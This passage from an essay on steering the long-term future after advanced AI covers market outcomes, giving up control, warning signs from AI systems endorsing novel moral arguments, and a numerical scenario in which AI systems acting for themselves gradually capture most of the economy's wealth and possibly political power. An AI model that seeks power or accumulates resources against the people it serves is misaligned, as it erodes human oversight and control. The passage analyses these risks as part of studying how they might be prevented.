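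Schmied thinks the burden of proof is on the optimists. In *The Darwinian Honeymoon* he says that getting outcompeted is the default outcome unless something unprecedented happens, such as a lock-in of values or a stable world government. A completed choice transition would be unprecedented in this way if it lasted.

### Whether an accepted force is still undirected

A force can be undirected even if those in control foresaw and accepted it, because approving a procedure is different from choosing its result. A legislature that decides to select jurors by lot doesn't choose the twelve people who serve. In the example, the coalition chose to use a market, but nobody in it chose the price of 10.4 credits.

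A group that can veto a result and lets it stand has arguably chosen it, if the group sees the result in time and understands it. For the cases in between, Assadi suggests counting a compromise as chosen if it is within the "bargaining range" of the dominant actors before events begin, meaning roughly that they could all have accepted it. We can apply the same test to the result of a procedure. The coalition's members would have accepted a somewhat higher price for computing power, so that result counts as chosen, but they would not have accepted 60 members losing their votes, so that result does not.

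New arguments are harder to classify. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that nobody can predict future knowledge in detail, because anyone who could predict it would already have it. So a steering group can't approve a moral theory before somebody thinks of it. The group could still examine the theory before acting on it, which is what *The Choice Transition* requires. But if the theory is persuasive, it may change the standards the group uses to judge it. The coalition, by contrast, can judge its market by standards it held before the market existed.

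One safeguard would be to ask AI systems that have not heard the argument. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if well-informed systems endorse something that less-informed versions of themselves strongly reject. However, a true discovery could set off the same warning. Many people in 1700 would have wrongly rejected the abolition of slavery. A group that always heeded the warning would therefore never learn anything surprising about ethics, though ignoring it would leave the group more open to persuasive but false arguments.

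### Giving up control on purpose

Those in control could also decide to stop steering. *The Choice Transition* says in a footnote that this seems unlikely in practice, citing AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any agent has a reason to keep it. The exception would be a group that valued a lack of control in itself, either from the start or after reflection.

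In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis argued that teachers should treat pupils as grown birds treat their young when teaching them to fly, not as a poultry-keeper treats young birds, shaping them for purposes they know nothing about. A generation that agreed with him might refuse to design its descendants' values even if it had the technology.

Giving up control completely is difficult, because someone else may take it. A group that wanted nobody to steer the future would have to stop every other group from doing so, which would itself require considerable control. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas similarly call avoiding a choice transition in the first place "a delicate balancing act".

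Giving up only some control is easier, and governments already do it. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut rates before elections. The government still sets the inflation target and can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances. A steering group could likewise hand over decisions and keep the right to take them back. But it would need to check that it could still use that right. The coalition also had the right to close its exchange, but lost it when most of its members lost their votes.

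#### The case for leaving markets free

Markets are an obvious place for a steering group to give up control, because they let people try products and ways of life that the group would never have thought of or approved.

Governments also have a mixed record of directing markets towards chosen goals. Tomašev and colleagues favour "mission economies", which direct investment towards problems such as climate change, but they acknowledge that the approach has not yet produced results in many of the areas where people have proposed it. Critics say that it relies too much on governments, picks winners, listens to too few groups, and causes harm in areas the mission ignores. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2025 traffic control study by Geffner and colleagues, in which a planner with direct control of most vehicles could not find a strategy that was both acceptable to each participant and able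 to withstand competition. Getting the greatest total benefit required decentralized competition. The study covers only one traffic problem, but it shows that more control doesn't always produce a better outcome, even for a capable planner.

Free markets could still slowly move wealth away from people. Suppose people start with nearly all the wealth, and AI systems that act for themselves capture a tenth of the returns on people's investments. If total wealth then grows a thousandfold, people's share falls to

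1000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.50

or about half. If the AI systems capture 30 per cent of the returns, people keep about 13 per cent. They would be far richer than before in both cases, but in the second they would be minority owners of the economy. If wealth could also buy political power, they might lose the ability to change the rules. A group that left markets free would therefore have a strong reason to keep votes, courts and the army off the market.
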